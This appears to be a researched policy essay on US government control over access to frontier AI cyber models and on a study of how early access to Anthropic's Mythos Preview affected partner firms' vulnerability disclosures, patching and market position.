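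In return, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It was still negotiating access for the rest of its Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones. The State of AI reports that Lutnick had kept the right to change the approved list at any time and to bring back licensing. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that Commerce could still withdraw access after lifting the controls.

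OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to only a small group on the same day that Mythos 5 came back. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported for the Associated Press that roughly 20 customers had approval and that OpenAI had not named any of them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the arrangement more mildly, saying that the government had asked for a limited preview and that OpenAI had shared the participants' names with it. OpenAI did not explain whether the government could veto participants or was just keeping track of them.

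The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer the center's questions, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July. The 13-day delay was short and well within the order's 30 days. But the order's framework did not exist yet, and OpenAI was negotiating under the threat, stated or not, that what had just happened to Anthropic would happen to it too.

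### Gold Eagle and the White House's denial

In mid-July the administration launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that the order had called for, in which government and companies work together to find and fix software flaws. CNBC reported that the programme would also put the White House in charge of approving which companies could use new models. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now dictating access, and one said that the government would have to explicitly approve the partners for future releases. ChinaTechNews reprinted the report as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

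A White House official denied this. The official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases, that meetings and tests are voluntary, and that the companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model.

The denial is plainly wrong for Mythos 5 in June. Anthropic could not legally give the model to foreign nationals without a licence, and Lutnick's letter listed the organisations that no longer needed one. The denial may be formally right for GPT-5.6 Sol, since OpenAI agreed to a request. But OpenAI had just seen officials shut down its rival's best product, so it would probably have agreed to most requests.

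CNBC's source seems to have been only partly right about what came next. Under Anthropic's October rules, the government joins the review only for Specialized Access, the tier with the fewest restrictions. Anthropic has not published what the government looks for in that review, or which side decides when they disagree.

### The unpublished framework

The order's 60-day deadline fell on 1 August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, and that the administration met the deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents. The order requires secrecy for the tests and the threshold, but not for the framework. The White House official who spoke to Axios did not claim that the framework was classified, and said only that the government need not broadcast everything that is unclassified.

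Officials briefed companies on 4 August. These included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. According to other reporting, smaller and open-source developers were generally excluded from the previews. The two accounts are consistent if a few small firms were invited and most were not. Companies that were not invited received no official information, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* adds that it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner.

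People briefed at the meetings described parts of the framework to Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework*. It covers models that have state-of-the-art capabilities, pose national security risks and are closed, meaning that the developer does not release the trained parameters. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the 30-day review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which of its own employees could use it, and log who did. Officials from several agencies would take part, and they wanted to see nearly finished models, not early versions.

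Open-weight models are exempt, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The exemption makes some sense, because the government cannot select a model's users once anyone can download it. But the government could still test such a model before release, when a warning would be most useful.

The exemption also limits what partner selection can achieve. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that CNBC described as having largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. If an open model reaches the same level at hacking, the partners lose their head start, whatever the government and the developer agreed. In principle, an American developer could also avoid review by publishing its model's parameters. That seems unlikely for a company that makes money by selling access, particularly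 when the review is voluntary and lasts a month at most.

In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, led the effort. Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026) reports that they argued the government has a basic duty to explain how it reviews frontier models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) adds that secrecy would probably reduce public trust. The organisers also wanted Congress to see the framework before legislating.

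Secrecy may also help the largest developers, as Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. A company that has read the rules can plan its testing, security and release date around them, while a smaller competitor has to guess. This matters most to a new company with a closed model near the threshold. Developers of open models lose less because they are exempt, though they have to rely on press reports to know about the exemption.

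The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Officials also told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration carries out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

### Is government selection an improvement?

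The administration argues that it can make powerful models safer without slowing the industry much. The Commerce Department pointed to the two weeks it took to approve Mythos 5's return. The government also has no cloud service to sell, so it could in principle choose a rural water company over a valuable customer.

The government's strongest qualification for helping to choose partners is that it knows things developers don't. Semafor reported that American officials worried Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China. The concern was reportedly about a South Korean telecommunications company. Anthropic's 50% ownership rule might not catch such a link, but an intelligence agency might know about a supplier relationship or a compromised executive. Outsiders cannot judge whether the concern was justified, which is a recurring problem with decisions based on secret information.

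The June suspension gives less reason to trust the government's technical judgement. Officials cut off all foreign users over a technique that, on the available evidence, gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. Defenders also lost access to both models. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards used before and after the suspension and agreed that both were extremely strong. If so, the government had the right experts and might have avoided the shutdown by using them better.

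Officials' discretion over early access worries people across the political spectrum. The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* reports that Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the order imperfect but a step in the right direction. He also saw a danger that officials could use the process against companies that clash with the administration, a concern covered in WinBuzzer's *New Trump AI Executive Order Seeks Early Frontier Model Access* (2026). Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that appointees were deciding company by company who got the newest models, with no law or oversight.

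Londoño's worry had a concrete basis, because Anthropic had been fighting the Pentagon for months over limits on military use of its models. The Defense Department had declared the company a supply-chain risk in March, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Anthropic had sued. In June, Commerce imposed controls on Anthropic by directive, while OpenAI received a request. The different treatment could reflect favouritism, but it could also have a simpler explanation, since Amazon's report was about Fable and OpenAI had not yet released its model. The administration limited OpenAI's release too, which counts against the idea that it was only punishing Anthropic. No public evidence shows that officials picked partners for their politics, but such evidence would be hard to find while lists such as OpenAI's stay private.

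A rejected organisation has little recourse. If Anthropic turns down the hospital software vendor from the earlier example for Defense Access, the vendor can apply again a week later. If a developer and the government leave it off a list of trusted partners, it has no published standard to cite and no way to appeal under the order, which expressly creates no rights enforceable against the government in court. The vendor might still sue under another law, as Legion LegalTech did, but the lawsuit could easily last longer than the partners' head start. A company with lobbyists in Washington can at least make its case informally.

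OpenAI complied with government approval but objected to it, saying the process should not become the "long-term default" because it would keep the best tools from users, companies, defenders and foreign partners. The objection is partly commercial, since OpenAI loses sales during a restricted preview. OpenAI also restricts access itself through Trusted Access for Cyber, but defenders can apply to that programme, and OpenAI described no way to apply for the June preview.

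Sacks made a different argument in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), warning that restricting American models would undermine the president's own strategy for beating China. He repeated this when Kimi K3 came out. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) raises the concern that restricted releases and export controls could concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies while drawing money and attention away from fixing weak computer systems. On this view, giving the government a say in choosing partners does little to spread power, because the government joins the companies that already had it.

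Anthropic wants a law that lets the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process with clear technical standards. That seems better than private selection or the improvised approvals of June. Threshold tests may have to stay secret so that developers cannot train models to score just below the cutoff. But the criteria for choosing partners and the reasons for rejecting applicants do not need to be secret, except where they would expose intelligence.

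Congress could write such rules. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December. A statute would need separate rules for choosing partners, because the power to block a model does not settle who should get it first.

### Restricting findings as well as models

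In December the dispute spread from the models to discoveries made with them. Anthropic and OpenAI had used AI to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret, and had told the government. The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026).

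The companies responded on 5 December in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

A secret finding is harder to use for defence than a restricted model. A Glasswing partner can use the model to search its own software and repair what it finds. But a weakness in a widely used encryption method may affect thousands of products from companies that don't know about it, and those companies may all have to switch to another method. Someone has to decide which companies to tell first, and each company told could leak the weakness. The NSA would be an awkward choice for that job because it breaks foreign codes as well as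 protecting American ones, so it could have its own uses for an unpublished weakness.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. Goldwasser writes that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

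## What early access did for the firms that had it

The firms in Project Glasswing disclosed far more flaws in their own products once they had Mythos Preview, including more dangerous ones. The estimated effect of early access depends on which firms they are compared with. Their disclosures more than doubled relative to those of Chinese firms, which could not use the model at all, and rose about 40% relative to those of other large firms outside China, though the true figure for the second comparison could be close to zero.

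Both estimates come from Mosk's November 2026 study, which uses public records of software flaws. A flaw that becomes public normally gets a number in an international system called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The record lists the product, the publication date, usually a severity score, and sometimes who found the flaw. Mosk collected all 176,384 CVEs published between January 2024 and October 2026, plus 720 flaws that appeared only in China's national database.

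Thirteen firms count as having early access: the eleven partners that Anthropic named at the launch, Anthropic itself, and IBM. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK. They make many of the same kinds of product as the early-access firms, but Anthropic's ownership rule excluded them for the whole period.

The Chinese firms also had AI tools, though weaker ones. On ExploitBench, which tests how well models write working exploits, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and the Chinese GLM-5.2 scored 21.4. So the study measures what a better model adds for firms that already have AI.

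### How the comparison works

Mosk uses difference-in-differences, which takes the growth in the comparison firms' flaw counts as an estimate of how much the partners' counts would have grown without early access. The partners' counts before and after April would not isolate the effect of early access alone, because public AI models were improving at the same time and more people were looking for bugs.

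Suppose a partner published 30 flaws a month before the launch and 70 after it, while a Chinese firm went from 10 to 12, a 20% increase. With the same increase, the partner would have published 36 a month. It published 70, so the estimated effect of access is a 94% increase. This estimate depends on the assumption that, without early access, the partner's count would have grown at the same rate as the Chinese firm's.

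Mosk does this for all 280 firms at once, over the twelve months from October 2025 to September 2026, with this equation:

log(1 + *N*ᵢₜ) = *α*ᵢ + *δ*ₜ + *β* (Glasswingᵢ × Postₜ) + *ε*ᵢₜ

*N*ᵢₜ is the number of flaws published in month *t* in firm *i*'s products. *α*ᵢ is the firm's usual level, which stops Microsoft's size from affecting the result, and *δ*ₜ is whatever affected every firm in that month. The part in brackets equals 1 for a partner from the month it got access (April, or May for IBM) and 0 otherwise. *β* is the effect of access, and *ε*ᵢₜ is what the equation leaves unexplained. Taking logarithms makes a rise from 10 to 20 count the same as a rise from 100 to 200. The equation adds 1 because many firms published no flaws in some months, and zero has no logarithm.

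Mosk estimates *β* at 0.784. Since *e*^0.784 is about 2.19, the partners published roughly 120% more flaws than they would have at the Chinese firms' growth rate. The average partner had been publishing 29 flaws a month. Adding the 1 back in gives 30, and 30 × 1.19 is about 36 extra flaws per firm per month.

With only 13 partners, the estimate is imprecise. A test designed for small groups gives a 95% range of 0.34 to 1.23, or between 40% and 240% more disclosures. But the result doesn't depend on any single partner. The estimate falls to 0.691 without Google and rises to 0.872 without the Linux Foundation.

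The added 1 also makes the formula understate growth when the counts are small. The average Chinese firm published less than one flaw a month, so this makes the partners look better by comparison. But when Mosk used a method that works on the counts directly, the estimate was larger, at 1.136, or about a tripling.

### Was it really early access?

Anthropic chose firms with a lot of widely used code, and these might have been diverging from the Chinese firms before they got access. Mosk finds no such trend in the months before access, and estimates an effect of about zero when he tests a false launch date one year earlier. The rise begins in March 2026, which fits Anthropic's statement at the launch that many partners had been using the model for several weeks. The main estimate counts March as a month without access, which probably makes it a little low.

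China's disclosure rules are another possible source of error. Since 2021, vendors there have had to report flaws to a ministry within two days and may not share details with most foreign organisations. If officials had started holding back more flaws in April, the partners would look better than they should. The public data show no sign of this. Flaws that Chinese vendors published themselves rose from 46 to 62 a month, and those published through independent bodies rose from 99 to 123.

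The number of flaws published by VulDB, an independent body that publishes many flaws in Chinese products, fell from 172 in April to 18 in July before recovering. This drop would exaggerate the partners' gain for a few months. Public data also cannot show any flaws that the Chinese authorities kept out of every database.

I would worry more about which model gets the credit.

Chinese firms could not use Anthropic's public models either, including Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. When Mosk adds a separate term for Opus 4.6, the effect of Mythos Preview falls to 0.486, or about 63%. The partners' American competitors could also buy Opus 4.6, so a good part of the lead over Chinese firms did not depend on early access. The split is rough because the partners were already using Mythos Preview in March, so the Opus 4.6 term includes some of its effect.

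The results are even harder to interpret because two later models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were released to the public well within the study period. By September the comparison was partly between firms that could buy American models and firms that could not.

### Against other large firms

Palo Alto Networks competes with Fortinet and Check Point, which could buy the public models, so Chinese router makers are the wrong comparison for judging the effect on competition. Mosk also compares the partners with 26 large firms outside China that were not named members at the launch, including Fortinet, Check Point, Oracle, Adobe, Intel and five big banks.

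The estimate is then 0.339, or about 40% more disclosures. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the standard error, runs from a slight fall to a doubling. Chance alone would produce a result this large a little under 10% of the time by one of Mosk's tests, and about 3% of the time by the other. This is weak evidence of an advantage over large rivals.

The comparison also covers only two months after the launch, and only one for IBM. It stops in May because Anthropic expanded Glasswing on 2 June, and some of the 26 may have been among the new members. The partners' lead over the Chinese firms was smaller in those two months than later, so some of the gap between 40% and 120% comes from timing.

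Some of the 26 comparison firms already had the model. Anthropic reported in May that one of them, Cloudflare, had used it to find 2,000 bugs. Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic’s Mythos as US Urges* (2026) reported that four others, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley, were testing it in April. According to techpartner.news' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*, Bank of America had been in Glasswing from the start.

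If some comparison firms also have the model, the gap between the groups understates the effect of access. These five probably make little difference, since the banks published no CVEs and Cloudflare published about one a month. A big software vendor among the 40 or more organisations Anthropic did not name would matter much more.

The firm-by-firm averages that Mosk reports show how uneven the increase was.

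| Firm | Group | Flaws per month, January 2024 to March 2026 | April and May 2026 | June to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Partner | 70 | 267 | 671 |
| Microsoft | Partner | 100 | 178 | 592 |
| IBM | Partner from May | 48 | 49 | 244 |
| Apple | Partner | 56 | 59 | 129 |
| CrowdStrike | Partner | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Oracle | Large non-Chinese | 28 | 67 | 719 |
| Adobe | Large non-Chinese | 64 | 53 | 144 |
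| Intel | Large non-Chinese | 26 | 13 | 18 |
| Huawei | Chinese | 19 | 16 | 12 |

Microsoft and Google accounted for roughly 70% of the partners' combined increase by the summer. Apple showed little increase in the first two months. Oracle, which Anthropic did not name as a launch partner, published more than either Microsoft or Google. It may have joined in June, or it may have used other models, since OpenAI had also given Oracle access to its trusted programme.

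The research organisation Epoch AI (2026) also found a rise in published flaws well beyond the partners. It followed 21 large software and hardware organisations, only some of them partners. Before the launch, these organisations had never published more than about 490 high- or critical-severity flaws in a month. They published about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July.

Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) covers everyone who issues CVEs. The number of flaws in the top two severity classes rose from about 2,000 in January to 2,600 in April and 8,000 in November. By November the public could use models stronger than Mythos Preview, at least with safeguards, so early access can't account for the whole increase.

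None of these figures isolates the effect on small firms. The 26 firms are all large, and Mosk does not estimate a separate effect for the thousands of smaller vendors in the data. A 40% lead over Oracle and Intel, if it is real, is little evidence of what early access does for a software company with 150 employees.

### Which flaws, and who found them

Mosk finds that the largest rise was in high-impact flaws, those whose potential damage is above the median, not in trivial bugs. The partners published about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws as the Chinese trend would predict, or 23 more per firm per month. They also published roughly twice as many flaws that an attacker can use over the internet without a password.

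The model seems to have helped with more than crashes. The number of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check, rose about as much as the number that a crash or a crafted input can reveal. Finding the first kind requires some understanding of what the program is supposed to do.

The clearest evidence that early access helped is the increase in flaws found by the partners' own staff. The average partner published about 4 such flaws a month before access and 32 a month afterwards. The partners do not seem to have been clearing a backlog of old reports, because the median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22.

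Even so, the partners' own teams account for only about a third of the increase. Flaws credited to outsiders rose from 18 to 54 per firm per month, a larger absolute rise than the teams' own, and the rest of the increase has no named finder. Some outsiders may have worked for other organisations with access, but individuals with no listed employer also tripled their finds, and they presumably had to use public models. Much of the rise in the partners' disclosures therefore came from people without Mythos Preview.

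A firm can also fix a flaw that its own staff found and never disclose it. Some of the eightfold increase could therefore come from partners deciding to disclose more of these flaws, perhaps to show results. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) attributes the general surge partly to AI and partly to changes in reporting.

### What happened to outside researchers

Outside researchers who earn bug bounties suddenly had to compete with vendors that had a better model than they did. Mosk followed 7,237 of these researchers, each of whom had found at least one flaw published in 2024, and compared them by how much of their work that year was on the partners' code.

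After the launch, researchers who had worked only on the partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than they would have without that exposure, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China. They were no more likely to stop reporting flaws altogether, and if anything they reported more in total.

For the 981 researchers who had done most of their 2024 work on the partners' code, the 57% decline amounts to about one fewer flaw per researcher every two years, because most of them find very few. The figure is also relative. Outside reports of flaws in the partners' code tripled overall, mostly because of newcomers, so the established researchers' share of the total fell.

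Part of the decline may have started earlier, since these researchers' finds in the partners' code were already gradually falling during 2025. The study counts credits, not income, so it doesn't measure whether the researchers earned less. Still, when researchers move to other firms' code, those firms get some of the benefit of Glasswing without being in it, provided they can handle the extra reports.

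### Attackers did not clearly lose ground

Publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it, so doubling disclosures could have led to more attacks. Mosk checked two catalogues of flaws that attackers are known to have used, one kept by the US government's cybersecurity agency and one by the security firm VulnCheck.

Before the launch, attackers exploited about 1.4% of the flaws in the partners' products within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms. The share of flaws that were zero-days, which attackers were already exploiting when they became public, fell by about 70% relative to the Chinese firms and 60% relative to the 26 large firms.

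These percentages can mislead. If a group of firms publishes 400 flaws a month and attackers use 6 of them, the share is 1.5%. If the firms then publish 1,000 and attackers still use 6, the share falls to 0.6%. This is roughly what happened, as attackers used about 6.5 of the partners' flaws a month within three months of publication, both before and after the launch.

The zero-day share is especially prone to this effect. Many zero-days are discovered because someone notices an attack, whereas flaws found by scanning code have usually not been exploited. Adding thousands of scanned flaws therefore lowers the zero-day share even if the number of zero-days stays the same. That number would have to fall to show that the partners were finding flaws before attackers did, and it did not change detectably.

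It may be too early to see such a fall. Before the launch, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September, and the partners together have only about four a month. Mosk's figures can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall. Mosk calls the drop in the exploited share suggestive, which seems right. The finding that the extra disclosures did not set off a wave of attacks is better supported.

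VulnCheck's own analysis is consistent with this. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counted about 200 flaws from all vendors that attackers used within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, in line with earlier figures. Of 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, attackers had used 14. The two analyses are not fully independent, since Mosk also relies on VulnCheck's catalogue. Garrity also found that attackers were getting faster, as the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80.

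### Finding outpaced fixing

On 22 May Anthropic reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in a month. Several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla, which was testing the model but was not a named launch partner, found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6.

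Firefox is the best case because Mozilla both found and repaired the flaws. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed. Together, the 13 firms in Mosk's study published only about 470 extra flaws of all severities a month. The two groups of firms differ, but not by enough to explain the gap, so most of the 10,000 were either waiting for a fix or in systems whose owners never publish their flaws.

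Mosk finds no sign that the partners became slower to fix flaws that others reported to them. The evidence comes from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to vendors and records when the vendors fix them. The data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. But even before access, the partners fixed only 28% of these flaws within 90 days. The measure also leaves out flaws that are still unfixed and unpublished, which is where a backlog would be.

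The backlog is easier to see in open-source software, because Anthropic publishes its own count. By 22 May it had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic said the patch count was low because most of the reports were less than 90 days old, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

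The first reason has weakened since then. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities and knew of patches for 97 of them, or 6%. By 2 November the patched share had doubled to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch had tripled, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. The true growth may be somewhat larger, because the November total leaves out many duplicates that earlier totals included, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

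Security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of patches suspicious and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details. Some of the details that have come out since are unflattering. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two severity classes, while the maintainers put only 51.3% there. Anthropic's public ledger also listed more withdrawn findings (245) than fixed ones (202).

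Outside firms confirmed 94% of the reviewed findings as real, but Anthropic includes in that figure bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. The low patch rate therefore reflects both real flaws that nobody has had time to repair and findings that maintainers do not consider worth repairing.

Firms do much better at fixing their own code. Anthropic says customers of Claude Security used the weaker Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They could do this without first persuading a volunteer in another organisation to read a report.

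### What partners gained and what their users gained

Some of the benefits went only to the partners. At one bank in the programme, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. Partners also learned about weaknesses in their internal systems months before outsiders had a comparable tool. These benefits helped partners against attackers, but may or may not also entrench them against competitors.

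When a cloud operator repairs its own servers, its customers benefit almost at once without doing anything. Public records miss most of this, so counting disclosures understates the gain for firms like Cloudflare. About 400 of Cloudflare's 2,000 bugs were severe, yet it published no CVEs in April or May, according to Mosk's data.

For software that people run themselves, the number of published flaws can overstate how much security improved. It counts only the flaws that somebody found, and nobody knows how many remain. Removing 100 flaws is a big improvement if the program had 200, but it hardly matters if the program had 20,000.

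The fix also has to reach users, and part of that process stayed fast. Organisations such as Debian and Red Hat package open-source software for others. Their security teams did not have Mythos Preview, according to Mosk, but they still shipped fixes for flaws in the partners' code in a median of one day, as they had before.

Mosk has no data on the last step, when users install the fixes, and that step has become harder. Marinho (2026), in *Microsoft Patch Tuesday August 2026*, counted patches for 418 flaws in a single monthly release, 62 of them critical. Microsoft bundles its patches, so a home user may only have to restart the computer, but a hospital may have to check first that an update won't break its scanners or records system, and it stays exposed until it installs the update.

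## Whether early access entrenches large firms

Project Glasswing helped its partners defend against attackers, but nobody seems to have published the market share or customer figures that would show whether it also gave them an advantage over competitors. The partners' lead lasted between six weeks and seven months, depending on what counts as an equivalent model, which is probably too short to entrench most firms. The risk is greater if the same firms get every new model first, or if they help write security standards that their rivals then have to meet.

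Early access entrenches a firm only if three things are true:

- The firm gains an advantage over its rivals, and not just over attackers.
- The advantage outlasts the head start.
- Rivals cannot get an equivalent elsewhere.

A bank that uses early access to a model to fix its payroll system becomes harder to steal from, but it doesn't win customers from other banks as a result. A firewall maker could gain more, because it can use the model to make the product it sells safer. If the safer product wins it a ten-year contract over a bidder that had no comparable model to work with, early access has entrenched the firewall maker.

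### How long the head start lasted

Many partners had Mythos Preview several weeks before the launch on 7 April, so mid-March is a reasonable starting date. The end date depends on what a rival would accept as a substitute.

The earliest plausible end date is 30 April. By then the UK AI Security Institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found it about as good at cyberattacks as Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete a simulated multi-stage attack on a company network, although the network had no active defences. Willison noted that day that GPT-5.5 was already generally available, unlike Mythos Preview.

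GPT-5.5 was an imperfect substitute for Mythos Preview. Mosk cites an academic test on 898 real flaws, in which Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for 157 and GPT-5.5 for 120. The public version of GPT-5.5 also restricted high-risk security work, so a rival needed OpenAI's trusted access to use it fully.

Chinese developers were further behind. Mosk reports that the UK institute found the best Chinese models performed about as well on cyber tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier. If the same lag applies to Mythos Preview, a Chinese equivalent would be due between August and November. It could arrive later, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large step forward.

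| What became available | When | Months after mid-March |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, which the UK institute rated about equal | By 30 April | 1.5 |
| Fable 5, with much security work blocked | 1 July | 3.5 |
| Code scans by Mythos 5 for business customers | 21 August | 5 |
| Direct use of Mythos 5.1 for approved applicants | 6 October | 7 |
| A Chinese equivalent, if the measured lag holds | August to November | 5 to 8 |
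| Similar models from many developers, as Anthropic forecast in June | December 2026 to June 2027 | 9 to 15 |

A rival that passed OpenAI's checks therefore waited about six weeks. One that needed Mythos itself waited five to seven months, unless Anthropic admitted it to Glasswing in June.

These figures are for Mythos Preview alone, but Glasswing members have since moved on to its successors. Anthropic says all three tiers of its October programme will include new models, which should shorten the wait for approved rivals. Under Executive Order 14409, however, trusted partners can get each covered model before everyone else, and the order doesn't limit how much earlier. A firm that is always a few months ahead has a lasting advantage, even if each head start is short.

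### How access could become a market advantage

The most obvious way early access could entrench large firms is by letting them sell safer products than their competitors. The competition scholar Singh (2026), in *The Antitrust Risks of Anthropic's Project Glasswing and the 'AI Avengers'*, gives the example of Google, which could secure its browser and other products while many of its competitors could not. Browsers are an awkward example because Mozilla was testing the model on Firefox, but the argument holds for any market where one seller had access and another did not.

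Customers can see the flaws that a vendor publishes but not the ones that remain in its product. The partners published far more flaws than before, and a buyer could take that as a sign of diligence or of bad software.

Even a convincing lead wins few customers in a few months. Suppose customers sign five-year contracts, spread evenly over time. About 12% of the contracts come up for renewal during a seven-month head start. If early access tips one in ten of those towards a partner, the partner gains about 1% of the market. But if the partner keeps a similar lead with every new model for five years, every contract comes up for renewal while it is ahead, and it gains about 10%.

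Security vendors can benefit from early access more directly, because they can use the model and also sell protection. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were launch partners, while smaller security firms had only public models. The company Simulint criticised this in a blog post titled *Would Palo Alto Exist in a Glasswing World?* Palo Alto Networks was once a newcomer, and a newcomer today would compete with incumbents that got the better tool first.

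Some competitors waited only a short time. Rapid7, another security vendor, had joined Glasswing by 9 June, although *Rapid7 Gains Access To Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (Woolwine, 2026) describes the purpose as internal defensive work. Cycode, which also sells security software, has advertised its place in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, when the programme covered only models weaker than Mythos. Vendors evidently think customers care about such access.

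Security vendors had to wait until at least August to build Mythos 5 into their products, but those that had used the model since March presumably started with an advantage. Vendors that Anthropic turned down could try OpenAI's similar scheme.

The research firm Forrester argues that finding bugs no longer sets security companies apart, and that customers will pay for help with interpreting the findings, deciding which matter, and fixing the bugs in a way that stands up legally. If so, a temporary lead in finding bugs is worth less than it seems. Forrester also expects many security vendors to depend on Anthropic, at least until the next capable model comes out. Anthropic both supplies these vendors and competes with them, since it sells its own scanner, Claude Security. Anthropic may have gained more from the programme than CrowdStrike did.

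Partners also built tools and trained staff. Anthropic, which considers checking and patching flaws the main bottleneck, says that by June many partners were using the model to write patches and to check code before release. A partner that reorganised this work in April had an advantage its rivals could not buy along with the model. Anthropic has reduced the gap a little by giving trusted security teams, on request, the tools it made to help partners search for flaws. Skill in prompting the model is probably not much of an advantage, since Anthropic engineers without security training got a working exploit from it overnight. Experience in sorting and fixing thousands of reported flaws should stay useful for longer.

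Some defensive work also improves the product in other ways. Anthropic suggests using the model to rebuild old programs in memory-safe languages, which prevent a common class of flaw. A partner that does this gets code that is safer and may also be easier to extend. Singh wants assurance that partners use the model only to make systems resilient and not to improve what they sell, but nobody could separate the two in a case like this.

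Partners with early access also learn what the next model can do before their rivals, so they can plan products, hiring and spending sooner. This advantage is brief because Anthropic now sells the same underlying model to the public as Fable, so rivals soon learn what it can do in most fields. Google needs the advance notice less than most partners because it builds its own frontier models.

The partners could also learn from one another, and at first Anthropic's confidentiality rules kept their findings inside the programme. While Glasswing still had around 50 members, Anthropic began letting them share findings and best practices with regulators, the public and other companies' security teams, according to Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos*. That helps outsiders, but partners don't have to share, so they can still report a bug without disclosing how they found it.

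Influence over the rules could be the longest-lasting advantage of early access. At the launch, Anthropic planned to work with leading security organisations on recommendations for disclosing flaws, updating software and setting standards in regulated industries. Singh warns that the group's best practices could become de facto standards that keep newcomers out.

A health regulator could require software suppliers to scan every release with a Mythos-class model and patch serious findings within 14 days. Microsoft could comply at once. Even with access to the same model, the hospital software vendor with 150 employees might not have enough programmers to meet the deadline. The rule would protect patients, but it would also favour Microsoft long after early access ended. This danger is still hypothetical, since no regulator appears to have adopted such a standard from Glasswing.

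### Evidence from the market

No published study seems to compare the partners' market shares, prices or customer wins before and after they got access. Mosk counts disclosed flaws, and even by that measure the evidence that the partners lead large rivals outside China is weak.

Share prices are the closest thing to market evidence. Shares in CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and other security firms fell in March, before Anthropic announced its partners. The fall reflects what investors thought of the model. Entrenchment would predict a rise, but the fall isn't evidence against it, because investors could not yet have been judging the value of a place in the programme.

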